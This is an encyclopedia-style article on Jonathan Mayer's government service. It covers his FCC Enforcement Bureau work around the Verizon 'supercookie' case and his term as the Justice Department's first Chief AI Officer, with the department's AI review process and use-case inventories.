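# Jonathan Mayer's government service at the FCC and the Justice Department

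## Mayer, Princeton's technology policy center and its route into government

Jonathan Mayer is an American computer scientist and lawyer who teaches at Princeton University. From late 2015 to 2017 he was chief technologist of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) Enforcement Bureau, which investigates and penalizes violations of communications law. From early 2024 to early 2025 he was the US Department of Justice's first Chief Science and Technology Advisor and its first Chief AI Officer, the official each large US agency must name to coordinate its use of artificial intelligence and manage the risks. At Princeton he belongs to the Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), which combines computer science and public policy. Others from the center have also served in government.

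### A career in and out of government

| Dates | Position |
|---|---|
| To 2009 | Undergraduate at Princeton |
| 2009–2018 | Stanford: law degree (2012 or 2013) and doctorate in computer science (2018) |
| 2011–2012 | Technology adviser, California Department of Justice |
| 2015–2017 | Chief technologist, FCC Enforcement Bureau |
| 2017–2018 | Technology and law adviser to Senator Kamala Harris |
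| From 2018 | Princeton faculty |
| January 2024 to early 2025 | US Department of Justice, on leave from Princeton |
| Since then | Back at Princeton, as associate professor |

Princeton University's *DOJ designates Mayer to serve as first chief science and technology adviser* gives the years of Mayer's degrees and the order of his posts, and Rascon, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, dates his earlier government jobs. The sources differ only on the law degree, which Princeton dates to 2013, while Stanford Law School's *Jonathan Mayer, JD ’12 (PhD ’18) is the Justice Department’s First AI Officer* puts him in the class of 2012.

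Mayer arrived at Princeton with no coding experience and majored in public policy. *Who's Afraid of Jonathan Mayer?* (Perlroth, 2016) reports that an introductory programming course caught his interest, and that he took an advanced computer security class with Edward Felten as a sophomore. Felten then supervised his senior thesis, on whether a web browser's characteristics, such as its time zone, screen resolution and plug-ins, form a fingerprint that lets a company track one person across the web. At Stanford he studied both law and engineering and became known for exposing undisclosed tracking by advertising companies. He found, for example, that Google's code bypassed the privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. That finding added momentum to an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which ended in a $22.5 million fine.

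Mayer advised the California Department of Justice while still a student and took the FCC job before finishing his doctorate. He had also worked in a Senate office by the time he joined the Princeton faculty in 2018.

Mayer was chief technologist of the FCC's Enforcement Bureau, a smaller job than chief technologist of the whole commission. The law firm Kelley Drye's note *FCC Enforcement Bureau Hires Privacy Advocate* (1 December 2015) correctly identifies his post. Scott Jordan, a computer science professor from the University of California, Irvine, held the commission-wide post at the time. The FCC's *Scott Jordan Named Chief Technology Officer* (2014) describes him as the senior adviser on technical matters across the agency, based in its Office of Strategic Planning and Policy Analysis. His university page, UC Irvine's *Scott Jordan*, gives the title as "Chief Technologist" instead and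 mentions advice on the 2015 Open Internet Order and the 2016 Broadband Privacy Order. Jordan planned to leave in December 2016. TV Technology's *Schulzrinne Returns to FCC as Senior Advisor* names Henning Schulzrinne, a Columbia professor who had already done the job from 2011 to 2014, as his successor.

Mayer joined the Justice Department at the end of January 2024, committing to at least 12 months and planning to return to Princeton. His Princeton University faculty page from that period is titled *Jonathan Mayer (on leave)*, and the current one, *Jonathan Mayer*, lists the Justice Department under previous public service.

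### CITP's people in government

CITP was founded in 2005 with Felten as its first director. Princeton Engineering's *Center for Information Technology Policy* describes it as a joint initiative of the engineering school and the School of Public and International Affairs. The center first became known for its research on electronic voting and government transparency. Arvind Narayanan, its director when Mayer left for the Justice Department, described a group based mainly in computer science that chooses research questions for their usefulness to society and policy. In Princeton Engineering's *Justice Department designates Mayer to serve as first chief science and technology adviser*, Narayanan also said the center had a long tradition of working directly with policymakers.

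Felten accounts for much of that tradition. The FTC made him its first chief technologist, and Princeton Alumni Weekly's *CITP director Felten to join Federal Trade Commission* (2010) reported a one-year leave beginning in January 2011. He stayed at the agency until August 2012. In May 2015 he became deputy US chief technology officer, a White House post, and took leave again until the end of 2016. Huber (2015), in *Felten Joins White House as Deputy Chief Technology Officer*, records both appointments and notes that Nick Feamster, another Princeton computer scientist, ran CITP in the meantime.

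Felten has said that AI probably took up more of his time at the White House than anything else. He led the administration's initiative on AI and machine learning, which included public workshops, briefings for officials, an interagency group and two public reports in the fall of 2016. In an interview after his return, published by Princeton University as *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017), he said most of his office worked on a "tour-of-duty model", in which people came from industry, universities or other agencies, stayed a couple of years and left. He wanted more computer scientists to do the same.

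In 2018 President Trump nominated Felten to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs for their effect on privacy, and the Senate confirmed him. On 21 January 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the new administration told Felten and a fellow member, Travis LeBlanc, to resign within two days or lose their seats. Neither resigned, and both were removed. In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) declared the removals unlawful, but in July the D.C. Circuit (2025) stayed that order while the government appealed. Felten's term was due to expire on 29 January 2025 in any case, though the district court held that he could stay on for a time afterward. Felten also worked with the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, well before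 Mayer served in the department, according to NITRD's *Ed Felten*, a biography from the federal program that coordinates computing research.

Joe Calandrino, who wrote his doctorate under Felten, is the clearest case of a government career among the center's alumni. He joined the FTC in 2016 as research director of its Office of Technology Research and Investigation, and in a post in the FTC's *Blog Posts Tagged with Office of Technology Research and Investigation (OTRI)*, he invited other computer scientists to take up consumer protection research. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, his work there included technical help on investigations, which makes it closer to Mayer's FCC job than anything Felten did at the White House. He also kept his ties to Princeton, announcing an annual workshop on technology and consumer protection with Narayanan on CITP's blog.

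### Whether "pipeline" is the right word

Two professors and one research director are a small number to have moved from CITP into government. Princeton Engineering's *Princeton center prepares a generation of leaders* profiles seven people who worked with Felten, none of whom had a full-time government job. Four were university professors and three worked at nonprofits, either Upturn, which David Robinson and Harlan Yu founded after meeting at CITP, or the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Some of their work did involve government. J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan testified to Congress about election security, and Dan Wallach of Rice University, whose doctorate predates the center, credits Felten's example for his own service on an Air Force advisory board. The article is a publicity piece, so it can't show what share of the center's former students entered government, but it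 would probably have included a few federal officials if the center had produced many.

CITP's Public Interest Technology Summer Fellowship tries to build a conventional pipeline into government by sending undergraduates to work in public agencies for about eight weeks. Mihir Kshirsagar of the center's Tech Policy Clinic created the program. The 2022 group had 19 students, five of them from Princeton, at offices that included the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the attorneys general of Iowa and Texas (Princeton CITP, 2022). The 2023 group had 13, four of them from Princeton (Waters, 2023, *CITP summer fellowship gives students hands-on experience with public interest technology*). The catalog entry for the program's grant report, *PRIN Public Interest Technology Summer Fellowship Year 2* (Kshirsagar and Chattopadhyay, 2023), includes "Career Pathways and Pipelines" among its keywords.

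But most of these students attend other universities, and a summer placement does not amount to a career. One Princeton fellow at the FTC told Waters that the program had made her confident she could be useful in the public sector, perhaps straight after graduation or some years later. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the program led to a government job. The placements have also spread beyond government. Princeton CITP's *Siegel PIT Summer Fellowship* (2024) lists a student at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit.

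The center's newest program mostly recruits people from government rather than sending them into it. Princeton CITP's *Announcing the Inaugural CITP Technology Fellows Program* (2025) describes paid projects for public bodies, at five to eight hours a month, for technologists who have already worked in or for government. The program aims to bring expertise to state and local regulators who lack it. The first group was to have six to ten members.

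Mayer only partly followed the route from CITP into government. He went to the FCC from Stanford, as a Princeton alumnus with no post at CITP. Fierce Network, a telecommunications news site, noted that he had studied under Felten, who was by then in the White House, but it did not credit Felten or CITP with arranging the job. Mayer's Senate post also came before his Princeton professorship. The Justice Department job was the only one of the three he took while on CITP's faculty.

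"Loan" describes the record better, because Felten went to Washington on leave twice and Mayer once, each with a professorship to return to. Professors from other universities did the same. Jordan and Schulzrinne, the FCC's commission-wide technologists in those years, both held professorships elsewhere.

### From bureau technologist to Chief AI Officer

Professors often served as agency technologists but almost never as Chief AI Officers, in large part because of the nature of the latter job.

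Mayer's job as a technologist in the FCC's enforcement bureau was to help investigate consumer problems with telephone, television and internet providers. A Chief AI Officer instead oversees the agency's own use of AI, including which systems use it, what could go wrong with them and who is responsible for them. The FCC chose to have the first position, while the White House ordered every agency to have the second.

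The order was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It covered AI across the economy and included instructions for how agencies should manage their own use of it. Attorney General Merrick Garland cited the order when he named Mayer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Designates Jonathan Mayer*. The announcement came on 22 February 2024, five weeks before the detailed rules existed.

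The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued those rules on 28 March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memo usually known by its number, M-24-10. Agencies had 60 days to designate a Chief AI Officer, and the 24 largest departments and agencies also had to set up an AI governance board in that time. Within 180 days, each agency had to publish either a plan for complying or a statement that it used no AI of the kind the memo covered. The Chief AI Officer's duties included the AI use case inventory, the agency's published yearly list of the ways it uses AI.

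The memo's strictest provisions applied to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses of AI. *U.S. OMB lays the groundwork for federal AI usage with memo*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists biometric identification, medical uses and election infrastructure among the uses the memo presumed to fall in these categories. According to Mintz's *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agencies had until 1 December 2024 to bring each such use up to a set of minimum safeguards, obtain a one-year extension or a waiver, or stop the use. Intelligence agencies were exempt.

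President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and on 3 April OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21. The new memo puts more weight on adopting AI quickly and removing bureaucratic obstacles, but it keeps much of the earlier system. AGORA's *Memo 25-21 (Accelerating Federal Use of AI)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, shows that agencies must still have a Chief AI Officer, must write an AI strategy and must apply risk management practices to "high-impact" AI, a single category that replaced the earlier two.

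In a 2025 Stanford study, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues examined how agencies filled the job under the first memo. They searched public sources on 266 federal agencies, with a cutoff of 20 October 2024, and interviewed some of the officers anonymously. Eighty agencies had disclosed who their Chief AI Officer was, and 71 of those officers (89 percent) also held another executive or administrative role, most often chief information officer. M-24-10 allowed this if the official had the right expertise and, at the largest agencies, senior rank.

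Only the Justice Department had brought in someone from outside government. The study does not name Mayer, but it describes the appointee as a professor of computer science and public and international affairs. His training was also unusual. Mayer has both a doctorate in computer science and a law degree, while three of the 80 officers had doctorates in computer science and three had law degrees.

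Agencies had sensible reasons to promote from within. Officers told Wang and colleagues that deadlines were tight and money was short, and that an insider already knew the agency's systems and the people who ran them. Agencies that asked Congress for money to support the office sought about $270,000 on average, excluding the Defense Department, which requested $435 million. The drawback was a lack of expertise. One interviewee thought there was too little knowledge of AI on the council where the Chief AI Officers met, and officers at larger agencies saw the benefit of a full-time post.

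The count covers only the officers whom agencies had disclosed, and 186 agencies had disclosed none. Many of those were small or part of a larger department, however, and the sample included all 24 of the biggest agencies, so a second outside appointment at that level is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The study classes Mayer as nongovernmental because his previous job was a professorship, but he had already worked for a state justice department, the FCC and a senator, so he was much less of an outsider than the label suggests.

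## Chief technologist of the FCC's Enforcement Bureau

The FCC announced on 24 November 2015 that it had hired Mayer, then 28. GigaLaw's *FCC Hires Lawyer to Focus on Security, Privacy Issues* (2015) describes his role as technical lead for the Enforcement Bureau's investigations, mostly on consumer protection and especially on security and privacy. An agency spokeswoman confirmed these duties to reporters. Mayer's biography for *Meet the Feds* (2016), a conference panel with Felten and the FTC's Lorrie Cranor, also lists network neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow lawful traffic or sell fast lanes.

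Stanford lent Mayer to the FCC on detail, and he remained a fellow of the Stanford Cyber Initiative. The published descriptions of his role include no power to penalize companies. The bureau's chief, Travis LeBlanc, could approve settlements, and the five commissioners voted on many of the larger fines.

### Why the bureau hired Mayer

Mayer had a record of finding out what companies' software did and comparing it with what the companies told the public. His best-known case involved Safari, Apple's browser, which blocks third-party cookies by default. A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in the browser, often an ID number for recognizing the same visitor later. A third-party cookie comes from a company other than the site the user is visiting, such as an advertiser.

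In *Safari Trackers* (2012), a post on his blog Web Policy, Mayer explained how Google got around Safari's block on third-party cookies. Safari made an exception when a user submitted a form to the third party. Some Google ads loaded an invisible page, and if the visitor was using Safari, Google's server replied with a blank form and a script that submitted it automatically. Safari then accepted a cookie from Google's advertising domain. Safari also let any company that already had a cookie in the browser set more of them, so Google's ordinary tracking cookie could follow. Mayer's group tried 400 browser identification strings to check that Google was treating Safari differently. They also found three smaller advertising companies using the same trick.

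The FTC's fine against Google depended on the company's own statements. According to MediaPost's *FCC Hires Online Tracking Expert Jonathan Mayer*, Google had told Safari users in its privacy policy that they wouldn't be tracked. In an earlier case, Mayer reported in 2011 that the advertising company Epic Marketplace was extracting people's web histories from their browsers, and the FTC later alleged that Epic had deceived users by leaving this out of its privacy policy. Such work is useful to an enforcement office because a test that contradicts a company's public statement provides most of what a deception case needs.

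The Century Foundation's *Jonathan Mayer Wins 2017 Janice Nittoli “Forward Thinking” Award* (2017) credits Mayer with a lead role in developing Do Not Track, a proposed standard for browsers to signal to websites that a user does not want to be tracked. He had also written code that would have made Firefox block third-party cookies by default, but Mozilla, Firefox's maker, decided not to use it.

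LeBlanc already knew Mayer. According to IAPP, they met during Mayer's Stanford years, when LeBlanc worked for California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, and Mayer advised her department. LeBlanc had set up the state's first units for high-tech crime and privacy enforcement. Mike Zaneis, general counsel of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, criticized the appointment, telling MediaPost that the FCC was following the FTC in hiring "very smart, but extremist, privacy advocates".

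### How Verizon's "supercookie" worked

In December 2012, Verizon Wireless began adding a line of text, which it called a Unique Identifier Header, to the web requests its customers sent over its network. The header contained a string of characters that stayed the same for each customer for some time, and Verizon used it to target advertisements. Because Verizon inserted the header in its network, customers could not delete it from their phones, and any website they reached over an unencrypted connection received it. Critics called it a supercookie, although it was not technically a cookie.

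Verizon did not disclose the practice until October 2014. Security researchers then warned that outside companies could use the header to follow people, and Verizon answered that this was unlikely. Mayer later found a company doing what the researchers had predicted. The header was public knowledge before he wrote about it, although Stanford CIS's *FCC hires a privacy guru to help lead its telecom investigations* reproduces a news item crediting him with having "busted" Verizon for the supercookie.

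*The Turn-Verizon Zombie Cookie*, which Mayer published on 14 January 2015, describes the search. He wrote a program that visited popular websites and erased its cookies after each page. The program sent a Verizon header with its requests on the first run but not the second. Mayer then looked for long cookie values that kept coming back only on the first run. One, which reappeared on more than a hundred pages, belonged to Turn, an advertising firm and Verizon partner.

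Direct requests to Turn's server confirmed it. Without a Verizon header, each request that carried no cookie got a new ID. With one, the server issued a new ID and immediately replaced it with the old one. Turn didn't even check that the header was real. Mayer sent a made-up header together with a cookie whose ID was 123456789, then sent the header alone, and the server returned 123456789. For a Verizon customer, the process went roughly like this:

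1. The customer opened a page with a Turn advertisement. Turn stored an ID in a cookie and recorded which Verizon header had arrived with it.
2. The customer deleted the cookie.
3. The customer opened another page with a Turn advertisement. The cookie was gone but the header was the same, so Turn looked up the old ID and put it back.

Mayer saw the restored ID pass between Turn and more than thirty other businesses, including Google, Facebook and Twitter, though he couldn't tell what they did with it. Verizon's opt-out stopped the company from supplying extra information about a customer but left the header in place. Turn's opt-out was a cookie, so customers who cleared their cookies lost the opt-out and got the tracking ID back.

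Turn defended the practice at first. Its chief privacy officer told ProPublica (2015) that the company was trying to use "the most persistent identifier that we can". Two days after Mayer's post, Turn said it would suspend the program by early February, according to the digital rights group EFF. Verizon held out about two weeks longer. EFF's *Under Senate Pressure, Verizon Improves Its Supercookie Opt-Out* (2015) records that one day after senators on the Commerce Committee sent Verizon a critical letter, the company agreed to let customers turn off the header itself.

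### The settlement, and Mayer's part in it

The Enforcement Bureau settled with Verizon on 7 March 2016. Arnold & Porter's *FCC Fines Verizon Wireless US$1.35 Million for Use of Tracking Cookies* (2016) sets out the terms. Besides the fine, Verizon accepted a three-year compliance plan. It had to get a customer's opt-in consent before sharing the header with another company for targeted advertising, but an opt-out was enough for sharing it within Verizon's corporate family, which by then included AOL. Verizon also had to generate the headers securely and keep removing them from business and government lines, which had never been eligible for its advertising programs. Data Protection Report's *Verizon settles FCC privacy investigation over use of supercookies* (2016) describes a more unusual term requiring the company's compliance officer or that officer's direct reports to hold a professional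 privacy certification.

Much of the settlement required what Verizon was already doing. It had updated its privacy policy and offered a working opt-out in March 2015, a year before the settlement. Verizon said in its response that it did not currently send the header to third parties for targeted advertising, so the opt-in rule restricted something it might do later. The company also argued that the header was more private than other advertising IDs because it changed automatically and often. Mayer had written in a footnote the year before that this rotation made Turn's cookie the more durable identifier. If the cookie remained when the header changed, Turn could attach the new header to the old ID.

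No published source shows that Mayer worked on the settlement. The bureau opened its investigation in December 2014, a month before he published his post and nearly a year before the FCC hired him. The FCC's press release, *FCC Settles Verizon “Supercookie” Probe, To Pay $1.35 Million* (2016), attributes the discovery about restored cookies to "news reports" and does not name him. The FCC's *Daily Digest* (2016) lists the settlement as an action of the bureau chief. AdExchanger's *Verizon Settles With The FCC On Supercookies And Finally Gets Serious* connects Mayer's research with the case and mentions that the FCC had since hired him, but does not say he had a role in the outcome.

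The closest thing to a first-hand account is the abstract for *Crumbling the Supercookie, and Other Ways the FCC Protects Your Internet Traffic* (2016), a talk that LeBlanc and Mayer gave at the Black Hat security conference that August. "We required Verizon to stop", they wrote, unless the customer consented. "We" here means the FCC, not necessarily Mayer himself. The next sentence also uses "we" for a settlement with the cable company Cox, which the bureau reached in November 2015, the month the FCC announced Mayer's hiring.

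The record doesn't show whether Mayer worked on the Verizon case. He may well have, since it was open for about his first three months and was the kind of investigation the FCC had hired him to lead on technical questions. The bureau may also have kept him off it because he had already publicly accused Verizon of making false statements.

Mayer's research mattered to the case regardless of who handled it. The bureau found that at least one Verizon partner had restored deleted cookies. Mayer had also suggested two legal grounds: Section 222 of the Communications Act, which requires carriers to protect customer information, and the FCC's power over deceptive statements by internet providers. The bureau's investigation was close to what he proposed, relying on Section 222 and the FCC's 2010 transparency rule, though he acknowledged that others had already made the argument about telecom privacy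 law.

### The dispute over FCC enforcement

Mayer joined a bureau that two of the FCC's five commissioners thought was out of control. O'Rielly (2015), a Republican commissioner, called its approach "dangerously misguided" in *FCC Enforcement*, a speech he gave that June. He said the bureau chased headlines, based some penalties loosely on a company's revenue and offered settlements on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. He also argued that counting fines as success was like measuring a city's safety by its arrests.

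O'Rielly's more serious complaint was that the bureau was making policy. In 2015 the FCC had extended Section 222 to broadband but had not yet written broadband privacy rules. The bureau announced that it would enforce the section anyway, asking whether providers had acted reasonably and in good faith. O'Rielly thought companies should know the rules before anyone penalized them. He pointed to a 2014 case against two phone companies, TerraCom and YourTel, in which the FCC declared for the first time that parts of the Act covered data security. In his post on Turn, Mayer had cited what appears to be the same case, describing it as a new theory that might be used against Verizon.

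Chairman Tom Wheeler defended the bureau at a House hearing late that year. He said its job was to hold companies to the rules: "That's not overly aggressive; that's basic consumer protection." Wilkinson Barker Knauer's *Enforcement Newsletter* (2016) reports the grades that the commissioners gave the bureau when asked. Wheeler and the two other Democrats gave it an A, O'Rielly gave it a D-minus, and Ajit Pai, the other Republican, graded it "not passing". Pai wanted the full commission to vote on large settlements. Republican committee leaders in the House asked for an audit of the bureau's management.

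Some of the bureau's other technical cases also drew objections. Cox paid $595,000 over a breach of its data systems, in the FCC's first privacy and data security action against a cable operator. Maureen Ohlhausen, an FTC commissioner, objected that the FCC seemed to hold Cox liable for the breach itself instead of asking whether its security had been reasonable. The FCC also voted 3–2 to propose a $718,000 fine against a contractor that had disconnected visitors' personal Wi-Fi hotspots at a convention center. Both dissenters said the law did not clearly forbid the disconnections. In June 2015 the FCC had proposed a $100 million fine against AT&T for misleading customers about speed limits on "unlimited" data plans. All of these cases began before or around the time Mayer arrived, and none of the accounts mentions him.

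Hiring Mayer partly answered O'Rielly's criticism that the bureau lacked the internet experts its new powers required. It did not address his criticism about policymaking, and on that issue the Verizon settlement does not fully support either side. The $1.35 million fine was tiny for Verizon, which called the settlement "amicable", so this was hardly the extortion O'Rielly described. But the bureau got one company to accept an opt-in requirement before the FCC had adopted any such rule for broadband. The settlement provided that a later FCC rule on the subject would replace its terms.

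### The broadband privacy rules and Mayer's departure

The FCC was already preparing that rule when Mayer arrived, according to the Benton Institute's *With the hiring of Jonathan Mayer, the FCC could soon get tougher*. In 2016 the agency proposed requiring internet providers to get a customer's opt-in consent before sharing information from or about that customer. This was the open rulemaking that O'Rielly had said should come before enforcement. LeBlanc and Mayer used part of their Black Hat session to explain to security researchers how to file comments. Verizon backed a more flexible plan from several trade associations, modeled on the privacy law that applied to other online companies.

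The Century Foundation said in an award announcement that Mayer "contributed substantially" to writing the rules. An award announcement is a favorable source, and this one doesn't specify which provisions he worked on, but it is more specific than anything on record about his investigations. Congress repealed the rules in 2017.

Mayer left the FCC in 2017, after a little over a year in the job. The Century Foundation wrote that year that he had left "earlier this year" and was already advising Harris, by then a senator, on data security, surveillance and net neutrality. The month is not documented. Some years later, under Chair Jessica Rosenworcel, the bureau created a chief technology officer post and gave it to Andy Hendrickson, a former Verizon executive. TV Technology's *FCC Names Former Verizon Exec as Enforcement Bureau’s First CTO* quotes the FCC's reason, a "revived focus on privacy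 and data protection".

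## The Justice Department post and the rules for the department's own AI

The Justice Department gave Mayer two titles, Chief Science and Technology Advisor and Chief AI Officer. According to the department's February 2024 announcement, as Chief Science and Technology Advisor he was to advise the Attorney General and other leaders on cybersecurity, AI and other new technology, and on recruiting technical staff. He was also to help the department's divisions, bureaus and offices, such as the FBI and the Civil Rights Division. As Chief AI Officer, he was to work on AI within the department and with other agencies, and to lead the new Emerging Technology Board. Mayer had started less than a month before the announcement, so it describes what the department wanted him to do.

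He worked in the Office of Legal Policy, which develops policy for the Attorney General and was assembling a team of technical and policy experts. By October the team was in place and he was leading it, according to the Department of Justice's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024). The team was identifying the technical staff the department already had, trying to simplify existing hiring powers and seeking new ones. The plan lists no author and refers to officials only by title, but Mayer held both titles when the department issued it.

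### Whom the Chief AI Officer reported to

Under the 2024 plan, the Chief AI Officer reported to the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-ranking official. In May 2026, the department advertised a single job with both of Mayer's titles. Under that posting, the officer reports to the Assistant Attorney General who heads the Office of Legal Policy, "or as otherwise delegated". Daniel Burrows has headed that office since February 2026. His duties also include regulation and the selection of federal judges, according to the Department of Justice's *Daniel E. Burrows*.

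This is formally a step down. The Deputy Attorney General has authority over the whole department, including the FBI and the Marshals Service, while the head of Legal Policy runs one component among many. A Chief AI Officer who has to tell the FBI to stop using a system is in a stronger position when the FBI reports to the same official. The practical difference may be smaller, though, because Mayer was also based in the Office of Legal Policy and the delegation wording lets the department choose a different supervisor.

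### How the department planned to approve or stop a use of AI

M-24-10, the White House budget office's memo on federal AI, left each agency to work out how to apply its safeguards. The Justice Department relied heavily on the Emerging Technology Board, which the Deputy Attorney General had set up. The Chief AI Officer chaired it unless the Deputy Attorney General attended. Twenty components had seats, from the FBI and the Bureau of Prisons to the Office of the Pardon Attorney. Under the plan, a use of AI would go through roughly these steps:

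1. A component reports a new or changed use and gives its own view of whether the use affects people's rights or safety.
2. The board reviews the report and consults the component. It gives priority to uses that raise new questions about the memo's categories.
3. The Chief AI Officer decides whether the use is rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Uses that the memo presumes to be in those categories go there unless unusual facts make them much less risky than normal.
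4. For a use in either category, the component puts the memo's minimum safeguards in place and documents them in an impact assessment. The Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties coordinates these assessments, which follow the model of the department's older privacy reviews.
5. The department measures how well the system works in real-world settings.
6. The Chief AI Officer decides whether the use complies. The officer can waive a safeguard, but must record the reasons and certify the waiver to the budget office. If a use neither complies nor has a waiver, the officer suspends its deployment or, if it is already running, terminates it.

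The last step meant that the Chief AI Officer could order the FBI to stop using a system, where an adviser could only have warned the bureau about it. The officer's decisions are subject to the general authority of the Attorney General and the Deputy Attorney General, so either could presumably overrule one. The plan mentions no case in which Mayer had used the power.

The process also depended on components reporting their AI uses. To catch anything they left out, the department planned to check its purchasing, privacy and information technology records. The Chief AI Officer would have to certify that every use left out of the public inventory met uniform criteria for omission. Some components were adding their own reviews. The FBI had an AI Ethics Council, and the Drug Enforcement Administration had its own Emerging Technology Board, but neither could replace the department-wide process.

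### The example of Clearview AI

The US Marshals Service uses Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that has collected billions of images from the internet, to help identify people it is investigating. The public record covers the first step of the process well but contains almost nothing about the later steps.

The Marshals reported their use of Clearview in 2024 and again in 2025, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. The evidence that the board reviewed it is only general. According to the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory*, representatives from the board and a working group went through the components' 2024 submissions, which included Clearview, with the Chief AI Officer. Classification should have been straightforward, because M-24-10 presumed that biometric identification needed the extra safeguards.

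FedScoop reports no impact assessment, test result, waiver or termination order for Clearview, but it quotes the limits that the inventory places on the tool. A match is only an "investigative lead", it is "never grounds for law enforcement actions", and officers must corroborate it by other means before acting on it. These are sensible rules for handling a match, but they don't measure how often Clearview matches the wrong person, which was the purpose of step 5.

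The Marshals were still using Clearview in 2025, so any order to stop can't have lasted. Their use of it might have complied with the rules, received a waiver or been under an extension when the rules changed in April 2025.

### Deadlines and limits

M-24-10's deadline was 1 December 2024. In its October plan, the Department of Justice aimed to finish impact assessments for its priority uses of AI in 2024 and for the rest in 2025. It would run pilot tests on selected uses in 2024 and test every rights-impacting or safety-impacting use in 2025. The department expected to need the memo's extension process for this schedule and hoped to make little use of waivers. Much of the work would therefore come due after the 12 months Mayer had committed to.

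The department acknowledged that its plan was seriously limited because most of its AI systems were commercial products, and it generally had no access to their code, models or data. It could still test these products by checking their answers against known cases, but it would struggle to find out why an answer was wrong. The board was to consider how to get more access through purchasing contracts.

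Tight resources and existing hiring powers also limited how many AI specialists the department could employ, and it called fixing this a priority. Even so, the Civil Rights Division had recently appointed its first chief technologist, to work on bias and discrimination involving AI, and the Antitrust Division was adding data scientists with help from a federal modernization fund.

### What the inventories counted

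The Justice Department's 2024 inventory has 241 entries. The department calls this a 1,507 percent increase from 2023, which implies 15 entries that year. FedScoop, however, says the department had reported four uses two years before the 2025 inventory.

Fifteen is the better figure, because a Department of Justice list that appears to be the 2023 inventory names at least six uses, including DEA algorithms for analyzing drug samples, an FBI tool for estimating the value of complaints as leads, and a Tax Division tool for finding privileged material. FedScoop's article mentions another in the FBI's 2023 inventory, Amazon's image analysis software Rekognition. The figure of four probably comes from an earlier year, since what looks like an older department inventory has answers for exactly four uses.

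Even the correct figure is a poor guide to how fast the department adopted AI, because a better survey finds more uses even if nobody has bought anything new. For 2024 the department wrote a standard template, sent component heads a memo on the requirements and planned focus groups to answer questions, and all 42 components responded. The number of entries also differs from the number of systems, because the department could list a commercial product once when several components used it for the same single purpose, and it combined its many tools for handling electronic evidence. It withheld some details as sensitive to law enforcement, but preferred publishing part of an entry to withholding all of it.

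The 2025 inventory is a better basis for comparison because it followed a full survey.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 15 (implied) | 241 | 315 |
| FBI entries | – | 19 | 50 |
| Civil Division entries | – | 1 | 17 |

Hansen reports in *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* that 188 of the 315 entries were in active use and that law enforcement accounted for about 62 percent of the deployed uses. The department classed 114 of the 315 as high-impact under M-25-21, the memo that replaced M-24-10. The Bureau of Prisons, for instance, predicts which newly admitted inmates are likely to misbehave and assigns security levels accordingly. The US attorneys' offices use a Palantir product to combine and analyze case information. The inventory also lists four "agentic" uses, up from none in 2024. These systems can carry out a series of steps with some independence.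 One of them is PATTERN, which estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend.

Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told FedScoop that such predictions rest on factors that often lead to bias, and that a tool like PATTERN could end up determining who gets access to programs and services. The 2024 plan's assessments and tests were meant to address such concerns, but the department was behind on them. Hansen reports that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment. Other components with high-impact uses said much the same, adding that the work was underway. The 2024 plan had aimed to finish all the assessments in 2025, but M-25-21 gave agencies until April 2026, so the FBI was behind schedule under the plan but had not yet violated the memo.

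The department left every risk management field blank for one use it had already labeled high-impact. The Marshals were considering Rekognition to find duplicate records by comparing photographs of new prisoners with those on file. They had not yet deployed it, so the blanks may only mean that the work had not begun, but the 2024 process was meant to finish the assessment before deployment.

The inventory is fairly secure. The department's AI page cites the Advancing American AI Act as the reason for publishing one each year, and a president can't end a statutory requirement by revoking an executive order. The page is now titled Department of Justice's *Super Intelligence*, after a September 2026 order renamed AI across the government.

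### The missing strategy

In late 2024 the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, criticized it for lacking an up-to-date public AI strategy. The inspector general acknowledged that the department had hired its first Chief Science and Technology Advisor and Chief AI Officer, but noted that its latest public strategy dated from 2020, before ChatGPT and the Biden order on AI. The inspector general wrote that the department "cannot afford to be reactive" to AI's risks.

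A department spokesperson pointed to the new compliance plan and the AI governance program and said the strategy was not due until March 2025, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department OIG calls out lack of an updated public AI strategy*. The reply was fair on the deadline, and the compliance plan gave more detail about who approves what than a strategy would need to. But the plan covered compliance with one memo and didn't set out where the department wanted to use AI or why.

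After the March deadline passed under the new administration, M-25-21 required agencies to publish a compliance plan and an AI strategy by the end of September 2025. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found neither from the Justice Department, which cited the government shutdown and indicated that it would post them later. The department was one of nine agencies, out of the roughly two dozen largest, that had published neither document.

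The shutdown can't explain the whole delay. The Department of Justice's *Fiscal Year 2025 Chief Data Officer Annual Report*, published in April 2026, still lists the strategy and compliance plan as work to be completed, along with an interim AI policy and a rubric for governing AI. High-impact uses had to meet the new memo's safeguards that same month. The department does not appear to have published the strategy or the plan since.

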